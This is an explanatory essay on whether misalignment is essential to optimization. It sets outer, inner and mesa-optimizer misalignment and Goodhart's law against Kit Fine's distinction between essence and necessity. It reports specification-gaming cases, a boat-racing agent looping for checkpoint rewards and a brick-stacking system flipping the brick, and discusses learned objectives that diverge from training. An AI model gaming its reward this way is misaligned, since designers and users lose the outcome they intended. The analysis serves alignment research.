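# Is misalignment part of the essence of optimization, or does it only accompany it?

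## What does it mean to say that optimizers must be misaligned?

An optimizer is a system or process that pushes outcomes towards those that rank high on some target. Examples include a chess program and the training procedure that adjusts a neural network until its error on a set of examples is small. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call an optimizer misaligned when what it does, or aims at, does not match what people want from it. Such mismatches are common, and several recent papers call them inevitable. "Inevitable" may mean that capable optimizers (those that reach high values of their target across a wide range of situations) usually end up misaligned, that they cannot avoid it, or that misalignment is part of what a capable optimizer is.

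### Intended, given and pursued objectives

A driver using a route planner wants to get home soon, but she also wants to arrive safely, avoid the lane that floods, and not speed past a school at closing time. All of this makes up the intended objective, which is what the designer, acting here for the driver, wants. Nobody can write it out in full for a computer, so the designer tells the planner only to minimise travel time. This is the given objective, which the designer specifies or trains the system on. In machine learning, it is usually a reward function or a loss function, a formula that scores the system's results.

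Now suppose the planner learned from a year of recorded journeys in which the motorway was nearly always fastest. Training may leave it with a tendency better described as "stay on the motorway" than as "minimise minutes". The pursued objective is the target that the finished system's behaviour in fact promotes, which here is motorway driving. ("Pursued" doesn't imply that the planner has wishes or awareness.) On most days the same route satisfies all three objectives. They call for different routes when the lane floods, or when a lorry overturns on the motorway and the planner sends the driver into the queue anyway.

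To say that a planner diverges from its objective is therefore incomplete without specifying which two objectives differ. The usual names for two of the gaps come from Evan Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Outer misalignment is a gap between the intended and given objectives, meaning that the designer asked for the wrong thing. Inner misalignment is a gap between the given and pursued objectives, meaning that training did not instil what the designer asked for.

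*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) retells Stuart Russell's illustration of outer misalignment, the story of King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch was granted literally and ruined him. In a more ordinary example, developers were training a system to stack a red brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

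Inner misalignment needs a different explanation, since the designer may have asked for exactly the right thing. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training can produce a model that itself searches for good answers according to its own objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training, because the two have to agree only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, and they frame the inner problem only for mesa-optimizers. But the route planner need not be a mesa-optimizer for its behaviour to promote something other than speed, since a fixed habit of favouring motorways is enough.

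The mismatch the driver cares about is the remaining one, between what she intended and what the planner pursues, and it is not simply the sum of the other two. If motorways happen to avoid both the school and the flooded lane, a planner with an inner misalignment, which favours motorways instead of minimizing travel time, may serve her better than one that does exactly what was specified.

### Falling short of a target

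Suppose instead that the planner's pursued objective really is to minimise travel time, but it finds a thirty-one-minute route when a twenty-nine-minute one exists. This is weak optimization, and calling it misalignment obscures the difference between pursuing the intended objective poorly and pursuing another one. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving the planner longer to search. A planner that weakly minimises travel time will probably find the quicker route, while one that pursues motorways will use the extra time to find a route with more motorway.

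Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, treat alignment as a relation between what someone aligns and what they align it to, and find competing concepts of it in the technical literature. Under one of these, which they call Task Reliability, a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs in at least one respect. Every imperfect optimizer is then misaligned by definition, and the thesis that optimizers must be misaligned means only that nothing is perfect. This kind of misalignment also decreases as the optimizer improves, which counts against blaming misalignment on capability. The thesis fits far better with another of their concepts, Takeover Avoidance, under which a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world.

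Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, report a similarly broad use of "inner misalignment", which covers the whole difference between the best possible model and the one that training yields. Part of that difference is a divergence between the objective the model was given and the one it pursues, as when a model trained on a finite set of photographs learns to look for foliage instead of insects. Another part is there only because the search for the best model is unfinished.

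### Goals, behaviour and principals

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing can be misaligned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) collects several answers. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and arises from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung uses the word more broadly, for goals, values or an objective function that don't correspond to the ones people wanted the system to have.

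The choice of definition matters less than how large a difference must be to count as misalignment. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned on the goal-based definition, and that this degree of misalignment should surprise nobody. If any difference is enough, universal misalignment is easy to believe but is little evidence of danger. For the argument he examines, Thorstad therefore defines much stronger kinds of misalignment, such as one in which a system gives far too little weight to the harm of human disempowerment. Showing that misalignment is inevitable in the weak sense doesn't support conclusions that require the strong sense.

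Defining misalignment by outcomes creates a different problem. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would reasonably have passed as aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging it by its eventual consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann objects that almost any harm can count as "unintended" when nobody fixed the intention beforehand, so misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Nothing could then count as evidence against the claim that every optimizer is misaligned. To test that claim, one has to fix the intended objective before looking at the results.

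One also has to specify whose objective it is. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) takes the economic concept of a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, and extends it to people whom an AI system affects. He argues that every instance of misalignment is relative to some principal. The route planner may be well aligned for the driver but badly aligned for the residents of a side street that it fills with through traffic. LaCroix concludes that complete alignment for all relevant principals is incoherent once a system is complex enough.

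That is a serious point about governance, but it does little to support a thesis about optimizers. People who want incompatible things will not all get them, whether an optimizer, a committee or a coin toss decides. The fair test of a claim about optimization as such is whether the system diverges from what a single, fixed principal wants.

### Goodhart's law

Much of the case for inevitability draws on Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy is an objective used in place of another that it only approximates. It may track the intended objective quite well until something optimizes hard for the proxy, and then the two can diverge.

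Maier and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It looped endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. The checkpoints were a proxy for racing well, and a reasonable one for a player who was going to race anyway. But the law concerns proxies, so it does not apply when the given objective is the intended one.

### Three strengths of the claim

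Once the pair of objectives, the principal and the threshold are settled, the ambiguity in "must" remains. It can carry any of these claims:

- The frequency claim: capable optimizers usually diverge. This says what tends to happen, or what to expect, and it survives exceptions.
- The modal claim: in every possible world, every capable optimizer diverges. A single possible exception refutes it, even one that nobody will ever build.
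- The essentialist claim: diverging is part of what it is to be a capable optimizer. An account of capable optimizers that left divergence out would be incomplete as an account of their nature.

The claim that optimizers must be misaligned is stronger than the claim that nobody can solve alignment, though the two are easy to confuse. The forum post *what do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* takes "unsolvable in principle" to mean that there are no possible worlds where people have solved alignment. But solving a problem ordinarily means having a reliable method, and a system might match its objective by luck, just as people win lotteries without a method for winning them. So even a proof that no reliable method exists would not show that optimizers must be misaligned.

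The essentialist claim is stronger still. If divergence is part of the nature of capable optimizers, then every possible capable optimizer diverges, which is the modal claim. The modal claim doesn't imply the essentialist one, because, as the philosopher Kit Fine argued, a thing can have a property necessarily without that property being part of its nature. For example, any route planner necessarily exists in a world where seven is prime, but explaining what a route planner is doesn't require mentioning seven.

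Divergence between the given objective and the intended one could be necessary because of something other than optimizers. Suppose that no human wish could be written down in full in any possible world. Every optimizer that worked from a written version of a human wish would then have an objective that differed from the intended one, but the explanation would lie in human wishes and the limits of writing. A weak optimizer would face the same divergence, and so would a clerk with a list of instructions. An essentialist who proved that optimizers must be misaligned would therefore still have to show that the misalignment comes from the nature of optimization.

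A further difficulty sits in the phrase "any given objective", or "whatever objective it is given". Write *G* for a given objective and *P*(*G*) for the objective that a system ends up pursuing after some method has trained or built it on *G*. The claim that capable optimizers diverge from any objective they are given then says that

*P*(*G*) ≠ *G*, for every objective *G* and every method that yields a capable optimizer.

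A single optimizer whose goal matches the intended goal *G* would refute the claim that optimizers must be misaligned. *G* could be "promote human flourishing", where a mismatch is easy to imagine, but it could also be "win at chess" or "put this list in alphabetical order". An argument that human values are too rich to specify applies only to the first of these. That argument also fails to establish the corresponding claim about outer misalignment, which is that no intention can be written down faithfully.

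Writers who call alignment impossible tend to limit the claim themselves. Großmann grants that "narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions". LaCroix says that systems with narrow targets and easily formalised objectives are well suited to alignment, and that this partly explains the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Such systems may not be capable in the relevant sense, since they do well only in a narrow range of situations. But that is a reason to limit the claim to capable optimizers, and does not support the claim that all optimizers must be misaligned.

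### Who asserts what

The boldest wording is in *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which calls the concept of a "safety-critical AI system", as traditional engineering understands it, a logical impossibility. Its theorems, however, concern how rare safe policies are and how hard it is to verify, learn or store them. Maier and colleagues call misspecification inevitable, and they call divergence between the developer's intent and the model's behaviour "unavoidable in practice". The qualifier "in practice" matters because they also describe an idealised case, with unrestricted capacity, perfect data and unlimited computing power, in which the trained model would satisfy the objective it was given. On their account, the limits of real training prevent this. When Großmann says that alignment is "not solvable", he means that nobody can reliably guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use.

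LaCroix comes closest to explicitly separating necessity from nature. He writes that employers and employees arrive with values of their own, so the potential for conflict is inherent in their dealings. He finds "no inherent misalignment" between a human principal and an AI agent, because programmers supply whatever objective the system has. In the same passage, he holds that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. He does not mention Fine and is not doing metaphysics, but he could not consistently make both claims about AI if he treated necessity and nature as the same thing.

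Many of the people most worried about misalignment do not think it is inescapable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if it were built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's companion site, describes alignment as "a very difficult challenge". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Yudkowsky and Soares are both associated, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development, and says its research leadership would put the probability above 90 per cent. This is a forecast, so it belongs with the frequency claim.

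Yudkowsky had already ruled out the stronger reading in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, where he wrote, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thought that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His standard for success is also far below a perfect match of objectives, since he would accept a powerful system that carried out some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

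None of these authors says that divergence is part of what an optimizer is. The essentialist claim is a reconstruction of the strongest form that the looser talk of inevitability could take. Russell perhaps comes closest when he warns, as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarizes him, that a sufficiently powerful optimizer will exploit any disparity between the objective people wrote down and the goal they had in mind. This describes how powerful optimizers behave as such, but the disparity they exploit is already there, and Russell attributes it to the people who wrote the objective.

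## How can a property be necessary without being essential?

Philosophers use the word "essential" in two senses. In the modal sense, a property is essential to a thing if the thing must have it. In the other, it is essential if it helps answer the question of what the thing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* calls this the whatness sense and describes it as the dominant use among analytic metaphysicians today. The two senses often apply to the same properties. Many people would say both that Socrates must be human and that being human is part of what he is.

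Kit Fine's *Essence and Modality* (1992, in print 1994) gives the best-known argument that a property can be necessary without being essential. If every necessary property were essential, a proof that capable optimizers must be misaligned would also prove that misalignment is part of their essence.

### The modal account of essence

According to the modal account of essence, the properties that make up what a thing is are exactly those it must have. On the simplest version, a property is essential to a thing if and only if the thing has it in every possible world. This causes trouble for things that might not have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog called Emma. In a world without Emma, she isn't anything, so she isn't a dog, and being a dog therefore counts as accidental to her. A second version avoids this by counting a property as essential to Emma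 if and only if she has it in every possible world in which she exists. G. E. Moore had earlier used identity as the condition instead of existence, but Fine argues that Moore's version amounts to one of the other two.

People ordinarily explain an essential property as one that a thing must have if it is to be the thing that it is. Fine finds it suspicious that no version of the modal account makes good sense of the "if" clause. On the simplest version the clause adds nothing, and on the version with the existence condition it is a strange way of saying "if it exists". He does not count this as an argument, and relies instead on a series of counterexamples.

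### Fine's counterexamples

Fine agrees with the modal account that a thing must have its essential properties, at least if it exists. He rejects its further claim that every property a thing must have is essential to it.

Take Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates, which set theorists write as {Socrates} and call his singleton. On standard views about sets, the following argument is sound:

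- Necessarily, if Socrates exists, then {Socrates} exists.
- Necessarily, if both exist, Socrates is a member of {Socrates}.
- So, necessarily, if Socrates exists, he is a member of {Socrates}.

On the modal account, belonging to this set is therefore essential to Socrates. But nobody has needed to know which sets a person belongs to in order to understand what a person is, and nothing in the nature of a person seems to require that sets exist.

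Having Socrates as its member is part of what the set {Socrates} is, since nothing else determines which set it is. The set's nature therefore involves Socrates, although his nature does not involve the set. The modal account cannot capture this asymmetry, because neither Socrates nor the set can exist without the other, and he is its member whenever they exist.

For readers who distrust sets, the Eiffel Tower provides another example. Socrates and the Tower are different things and could not have been the same thing, so Socrates must have the property of being distinct from the Tower. But this property is hardly part of what he is, since nothing in his nature connects him with that tower in particular.

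The next counterexample works with any necessary truth. There must be infinitely many prime numbers, so Socrates must be such that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and on the modal account this too is part of his essence. True statements about a thing's essence are also necessarily true, so the essence of the Eiffel Tower would include the fact that Socrates is essentially a person. Fine remarks that anyone who had fully worked out the nature of one thing would have worked out the nature of everything.

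One more problem affects only the version with the existence condition. That version makes existence essential to Socrates, because it is trivially true that he must exist if he exists. It may also make his parents' existence essential to him, if he could not have had other parents.

Fine argues that the account can't be repaired by requiring an essential property to be relevant to its bearer, because a single relation connects Socrates with the set that has him as its only member. To say that this relation is relevant to the set but not to Socrates, one would already have to know what each of them essentially is. Excluding properties that everything must have, such as being such that there are infinitely many primes, does not help either. Being human and such that there are infinitely many primes is a property that Socrates must have and the Eiffel Tower lacks, so this exclusion does not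 cover it.

Fine also argues against every modal account at once. Imagine two philosophers who agree on all the modal facts about people, minds and bodies. Both hold that a person, his mind and his body are three distinct things, that each person must have exactly one mind and one body, and that none of the three could have been matched with a different person, mind or body. One philosopher takes minds and bodies to be abstractions from the person. On her view, it is part of what a body is to belong to this person, but not part of what the person is to have this body. The other takes the person and the mind to be abstractions from the body, and so holds the reverse. They disagree about essence though they agree about everything that is necessary, which should be impossible if any modal criterion of essence were correct.

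Timothy Williamson, in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, observes that this argument assumes that facts about essence are not modal facts, which is the point at issue. Two people can agree about everything described in one vocabulary and disagree about something described in another, even when both vocabularies concern the same facts. For example, the concept of gold differs from the concept of the element with atomic number 79, although gold is that element. So the disagreement about mind and body shows that "essential" and "necessary" differ in meaning, but it leaves open whether they apply to different things.

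Fine sometimes asks readers only to find his verdict about Socrates and the set intelligible, not to accept it, because a definition of essence should not settle a substantive dispute in advance. Correia (2007) also puts the objections in this form in *(Finean) Essence and (Priorean) Modality*. Someone may coherently hold that Socrates must belong to {Socrates} and deny that this is part of his essence, but the modal account wrongly makes that position contradictory.

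### The source of a necessity

Fine explains these failures by saying that every necessity has a source. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set {Socrates} because of what that set is, and 2 is necessarily a number because of what 2 is. But calling a truth necessary doesn't identify the thing whose nature makes it necessary. Fine compares this to knowing what is believed in a community without knowing who believes it. We couldn't work out what any particular member believes from a complete list of those beliefs, and for the same reason we couldn't work out the essence of Socrates from a complete list of necessary truths.

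He suggests that people miss this because they confuse the subject of a sentence with the source of its necessity. Since "{2} contains 2" is about a set, people naturally suppose that something about the set makes it necessary. But the sentence can be reworded as "2 belongs to {2}", which makes the number 2 the subject without changing the source of the necessity.

It is easy to make the same mistake with optimizers. Suppose that every capable optimizer must end up pursuing an objective different from the one its designers gave it. The subject of that sentence is optimizers. We could report the same fact by saying that no objective passes unchanged into a capable optimizer, which makes objectives the subject. We can't tell from either wording whether the necessity comes from optimizers, from objectives, or from the methods meant to give an optimizer its objective.

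Fine rejects the definition of essence in terms of necessity and instead defines necessity in terms of essence. On his view, a truth is metaphysically necessary if it is true in virtue of the nature of all things. Correia's *On the Reduction of Necessity to Essence* summarises how Fine extends this to other kinds of necessity: conceptual necessities are true in virtue of the nature of all concepts, and logical necessities in virtue of the nature of all logical concepts. Fine does not define essence itself, but models it on the definition of a word. "All bachelors are unmarried men" is true because of what "bachelor" means, not because of what "unmarried" or "man" means. Similarly, a real definition states what a thing is, as an ordinary definition states what a word means.

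### Essences of properties, and what follows from them

Most of Fine's examples concern individuals, whereas a claim about capable optimizers concerns a way for things to be. Correia's *Generic Essence, Objectual Essence, and Modality* distinguishes the two kinds of essence. The answer to "What is Socrates?" is about an object and gives an objectual essence, while the answer to "What is it to be virtuous?" gives a generic essence and need not be about any object. Correia argues that generic essence cannot be understood in terms of objectual essence.

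The difference matters because most things have some properties that aren't part of their nature. Being unmarried is part of what it is to be a bachelor, but it isn't part of what John the bachelor is, since he might have married last spring. Similarly, a neural network that has become a capable optimizer might have remained untrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a plausible link between the two kinds of essence: if being *F* is part of what a thing is, and being *G* is part of what it is to be *F*, then being *G* is part of what the thing is. The essentialist claim about optimizers is generic, so it can be true even if no particular network is an optimizer by nature.

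A thing's definition also has logical consequences. Han (2023), in *Essence and Thisness*, gives the example of {Socrates}, defined as the set whose only member is Socrates. It follows that {Socrates} has a member. This is true because of what the set is, but it need not be listed separately in the definition. Fine calls the truths that directly define a thing its constitutive essence. Its consequential essence also includes what follows logically from those truths, within certain limits.

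The line between constitutive and consequential essence is not easy to draw. As *On the Reduction of Constitutive to Consequential Essence* (2022) explains, Fine starts from the consequential essence and removes every truth that is there partly because of other truths. The paper objects that this also removes truths that clearly belong in some definitions. Han raises a different objection. Socrates must be identical to Socrates, so on Fine's view this needs a source in some essence. But "being identical to Socrates" can't explain what Socrates is without circularity, and it does not seem to follow from a definition such as "Socrates is a person". Han concludes that an individual's constitutive essence includes its being this very individual, which no definition captures. This difficulty concerns individuals, and it's not obvious that a general property such as being a capable optimizer raises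 it.

Older philosophers used the term propria (singular "proprium") for properties that a thing cannot lack but that do not make it what it is. Bassford, in *Essence and Modality: Continued Debate*, gives several traditional or possible examples, including a triangle's having angles that add up to 180 degrees, Socrates's capacity to get a joke, and the solubility of salt in water. Bassford reports that Fine treats propria as a kind of consequential essence, but Bassford denies that they are essences at all. On either view, a definition of the triangle need not mention degrees.

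A triangle's angle sum does not follow by logic alone from the definition of a triangle as a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Euclid's proof also relies on his postulate about parallel lines. That postulate fails on the surface of a sphere, where a figure made from three of the straightest available lines has angles that add up to more than 180 degrees. The angle sum is therefore necessary because of what flat space is as well as what triangles are.

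Fine's view allows a necessary truth to hold in virtue of several natures together, which he needs to explain why Socrates is necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower. Neither nature alone makes them distinct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as plausible that the two jointly do. This is a collective essence. A necessary misalignment could also have a collective source, such as the nature of optimization together with the nature of a finite set of training examples. It would then be a mistake to attribute the misalignment to optimization alone.

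### Did anyone hold the modal account?

Robertson Ishii (2024), in *Two Senses of 'Essence' and a Straw Man*, agrees with Fine that the modal account is false but argues that hardly anyone held it. Philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s mostly used "essential" as a name for the properties a thing must have, without offering a theory of what things are. Her best evidence is Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, the lectures that set the terms for the period. One of Kripke's examples of an essential property is Queen Elizabeth's not being a child of the Trumans. Nobody would give that as an answer to "What is Queen Elizabeth?", so it is hard to believe that Kripke was using the word in Fine's sense.

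Bassford gives a different history, in which almost all essentialists from the 1950s to the 1990s accepted modalism, the family of views that includes the modal account. He cites Alvin Plantinga, among others, who called a property essential to Socrates if Socrates has it and no possible world contains him with its opposite. But someone who writes a sentence like that may only be stating how they will use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Robertson Ishii's paper, reports that both Kripke and Plantinga denied in personal communication that they had ever held the modal account.

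Robertson Ishii's argument makes Fine's point much less dramatic but leaves his distinction intact. She says that the falsity of the modal account is hardly open to doubt, and recalls that her teachers used similar examples in the 1980s to distinguish the two senses of "essential". People still confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to the introduction of a 2024 handbook on essence, which argues that because being a philosopher is no part of what Socrates is, he could have existed without being one. The conclusion is true, but the general principle behind it would falsely imply that Socrates could exist without belonging to {Socrates}.

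### Attempts to repair the modal account

Many philosophers accept Fine's counterexamples and respond by adding a condition beyond necessity. Nathan Wildman proposes that a property is essential to a thing if the thing must have it and the property is sparse. Sparse properties underlie real similarities between things, track causal powers, and figure in scientific descriptions of the world. Being human plausibly meets both conditions. Everything must have the property of being such that 2 + 2 = 4, but that property isn't sparse, since sharing it doesn't make things resemble each other.

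The singleton is harder, because the filter seems to have to treat membership the same way for a set and for its member. If membership carves nature at its joints, then belonging to {Socrates} is essential to Socrates, which Wildman accepts. If it does not, then having Socrates as a member is not essential to {Socrates}, and Bassford thinks defenders of the filter would do best to accept this result. Thiago de Melo instead makes the test relative to a kind of thing and a place in the relation, so that membership passes the test for sets but not for the people in them.

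De Melo's version gives the right answers, but Koslicki, in *Modality and Essence in Contemporary Metaphysics*, doubts that anybody could apply it without implicitly relying on facts about what sets and people are. She objects to the whole approach because it classifies properties in advance, when the same relation can belong to the nature of only one of the two things it relates. If a philosopher must rely on the natures of things to apply the filter, it would be simpler to start from those natures, as Fine does.

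A different filter, defended by David Denby and Gaétan Bovey, admits only intrinsic properties, which are roughly those a thing has in itself and not through its relations to other things. It handles the singleton well, since {Socrates} plausibly has its member intrinsically, whereas Socrates is not intrinsically a member of anything. But it may exclude too much. Some philosophers think that coming from a particular sperm and egg is part of what a given person is, and this looks like a relation to something else. The filter would also prevent misalignment from being essential to any individual optimizer, because whether a system's pursued objective differs from its given objective depends partly on what its designers asked for. This settles the question suspiciously fast, since the filter was introduced to handle Socrates and his set and should not by itself decide a debate about optimization.

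Bassford's main objection to the joint-carving filter is that it lets through propria, which are necessary but not essential properties. He argues that Socrates must be either sighted or blind, where "blind" means deprived of sight. This property marks a real similarity among creatures of a visual kind, has to do with their causal powers, and matters to a science, optometry. It therefore passes the filter, yet it is not part of what Socrates is. A modalist could deny that properties of the form "this or that" are ever essential, but Bassford replies that to be an animal is to be a mammal or a reptile or a fish, and so on, and being an animal does seem essential to Socrates. The example is debatable, since Socrates could perhaps have existed without being either sighted or blind in this sense.

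Even if the example is doubtful, any filter that admits a thing's important necessary properties will also admit important properties that merely follow from what the thing is. Bassford adds that essences are supposed to explain a thing's other properties, and not the other way around. In an example he borrows, a heart's function of circulating blood explains the sound it makes, but the sound does not explain the function. If capable optimizers were necessarily misaligned, that fact would be of great scientific importance, so the filter might well count misalignment as essential even if it were only an effect of something more basic.

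Correia avoids filters by changing the notion of possibility. Suppose that God and Satan both exist necessarily, and that God's nature prevents anyone else from ruling the universe. Then Satan cannot rule it, but the obstacle lies in God's nature rather than in Satan's ruling. Correia calls a state of affairs locally impossible only if the obstacle lies in that state of affairs itself, as when Socrates is both human and not human. On his account, a property is essential to a thing if the thing has it in every locally possible world in which the thing is something at all. Fine's counterexamples then fail, because some locally possible worlds contain Socrates but leave out his connection with the set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine has expressed some sympathy for this account. The account defines essence in modal terms, but only by building the source of an impossibility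 into the meaning of "possible".

### Are judgements about essence reliable?

Williamson questions the judgements on which Fine's counterexamples depend. He asks his readers to think of the natural numbers as built up from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. On this picture, it seems essential to 8 that it is 7 + 1, because 8 is built from 7, but it doesn't seem essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1, because 9 is built later. Fine's judgements about Socrates and {Socrates} follow the same pattern.

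But 7 + 1 and 9 − 1 are the same number. Williamson argues that arithmetical expressions like these affect the truth of a sentence only through the number they refer to. So if it is essential to 8 that it is 8, it is also essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1, and he considers the contrary judgement an illusion. He attributes it to a heuristic, a quick mental rule that usually works but sometimes fails, and thinks the same heuristic produces Fine's verdicts about Socrates. He suggests that a theory designed to fit every such verdict is relying on bad data.

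Williamson's proof does not apply directly to the singleton case, because it depends on replacing one expression for 8 with another, whereas "Socrates belongs to {Socrates}" relates Socrates to a different thing, the set. Williamson argues that Fine's verdict comes from an untrustworthy source, which is weaker than showing that the verdict is false. A defender of Fine can also point to the many verdicts that agree across different cases, as Bassford does in reply to a similar complaint about intuitions. Bassford treats intuitions as opinions of varying firmness, which philosophers should bring into balance with their theories, and concludes that the best balance excludes the modal account.

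Williamson's argument gives a reason not to rely on the feeling that misalignment is built into optimization, or that it comes from outside, through badly written objectives. Neither feeling is good evidence about the source of a necessity, so an argument has to show which facts about optimization the necessity depends on.

### The two claims in symbols

With these distinctions, we can write the modal claim and the essentialist claim about optimizers in one line each. Let *Ox* mean that *x* is a capable optimizer. Divergence needs a fixed pair of objectives, so let *Dx* mean that the objective *x* pursues differs from the one its designers gave it. ∀*x* means "for every *x*", the arrow means "if … then", and the box, □, means "necessarily". Fine adds a subscript to the box to show the source of the necessity, so □ₒ means "it is true in virtue of what it is to be a capable optimizer that".

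- Modal claim: □ ∀*x*(*Ox* → *Dx*)
- Essentialist claim: □ₒ ∀*x*(*Ox* → *Dx*)

The two claims differ only in the subscript. In the modal claim, the box governs the entire sentence, which means that no possible world contains a capable optimizer that does not diverge. Even if this is true, a system that diverges in the actual world might not have diverged, because it might have stayed untrained and never become a capable optimizer.

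The subscripted box has a looser and a stricter reading. Read as a claim about consequential essence, the essentialist formula is true if divergence follows logically from a correct definition of capable optimizers. Read as a claim about constitutive essence, it requires the definition itself to mention divergence. The stricter reading is the one on which diverging is literally part of what it is to be a capable optimizer. If the property only follows from the definition, it is a proprium, like the capacity to get a joke. (Both readings assume that there is such a thing as what it is to be a capable optimizer, which someone could dispute.)

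On Fine's view, the essentialist claim implies the modal claim on either reading. Whatever is true in virtue of some natures is also true in virtue of any larger collection of natures that includes them. What is true in virtue of the nature of capable optimizers is therefore true in virtue of the nature of all things, and for Fine that is what necessity is. Writing *A* for any sentence,

if □ₒ*A*, then □*A*.

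The argument assumes that properties have natures. Fine's wording allows this, since his sources of necessity include concepts and "entities of some other kind" as well as individuals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mackie (2020), Leech (2021) and others have attacked the step from essence to necessity. A statement of what Socrates is describes him as he is, and ruling out a world in which he is something else seems to require a further premise. Fine supplies one by defining necessity in terms of essence, but a critic can reject the definition. The doubt is weaker for properties. It is hard to describe a world in which some bachelor is married, because a man who is married there is not a bachelor there. If diverging really were part of what it is to be a capable optimizer, a system that did not diverge would not be one for the same reason. But an essentialist who gave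 up Fine's definition would have to argue separately for the step from essence to necessity.

The converse inference, from □*A* to □ₒ*A*, is invalid. If *A* says that every capable optimizer is such that seven is prime, as in the earlier example, then □*A* is true and □ₒ*A* is false. The essentialist claim about divergence may still be true, but it doesn't follow from the modal claim by logic alone.

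On Fine's view, if the modal claim is true, some natures together make every capable optimizer diverge, but the claim doesn't settle which natures those are. In the earlier case, the gap is between the intended and given objectives, because nobody can write down human wishes in full. The right subscript there might be *h*, for the nature of human wishes, and the limits of writing might be a further source of the gap.

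## Does the definition of optimization mention divergence?

If divergence is part of what it is to be a capable optimizer, a correct definition of a capable optimizer should mention or imply it. Researchers have proposed several definitions of optimization, which differ on whether it depends on a process's results, its internal workings, or how it recovers from interference. All of them give the optimizer a target. Someone who thinks misalignment is essential to optimization needs a definition that also makes this target differ from what somebody asked for.

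### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by how improbable an equally good result would be without it. The measure needs a list of possible outcomes and an ordering that ranks them from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one and divides by the total number. The optimization power in bits is the number of times one would have to halve the whole space to get down to that fraction. (If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, one weights them instead of counting.)

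Suppose a route planner chooses among 1,024 routes, and only three others are at least as quick as the one it picks. Four routes out of 1,024 is one in 256, so the planner has exerted 8 bits of optimization towards short travel times. If its route also has more motorway than any other, that is one in 1,024, or 10 bits towards motorway driving. But once the driver takes a school and a flooded lane into account, half of all the routes would suit her at least as well, so the planner has exerted only 1 bit towards what she wants.

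The differences between these figures may be good evidence that the planner diverges from what the driver wants, but the measure doesn't require them to differ. A planner whose route ranked first in all three orderings, without ties, would score 10 bits on each. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, treats preferences over outcomes as an input. The person measuring has to supply these preferences, along with another input, a default distribution that describes what one would expect if nobody acted.

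The measure cannot identify a system's target by itself, because every outcome ranks first in some ordering. If thirty coin tosses give a random-looking string, someone could always claim that some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky proposes that we attribute a target to a system only if doing so shortens our total description of what happens. With a long record of the planner's choices, this test could show that the planner pursues motorways. To find out whether the planner diverges, we would still have to compare that target with the one its designers gave it.

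Adding the word "capable" does not change this. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is close to reaching high values of a target in a wide range of situations. The words "efficient" and "cross-domain" do not specify the target.

### Searching for options

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that compares thousands of continuations by their scores is an optimizer in this sense. A neural network that classifies images usually isn't, but its training procedure is, because it searches through possible network settings for ones that produce few errors.

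The objective has to be represented inside the system, but it can be any objective. When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the model "robustly aligned" if its objective reliably agrees with the training objective, even on unfamiliar data. They do not claim that training will produce such models, but the term would be contradictory if an optimizer's objective had to differ from the one used to train it.

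### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The definition requires neither a search nor an explicit objective.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone changes the current guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Similarly, builders with materials and a blueprint will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit if something pushes it into a new one.

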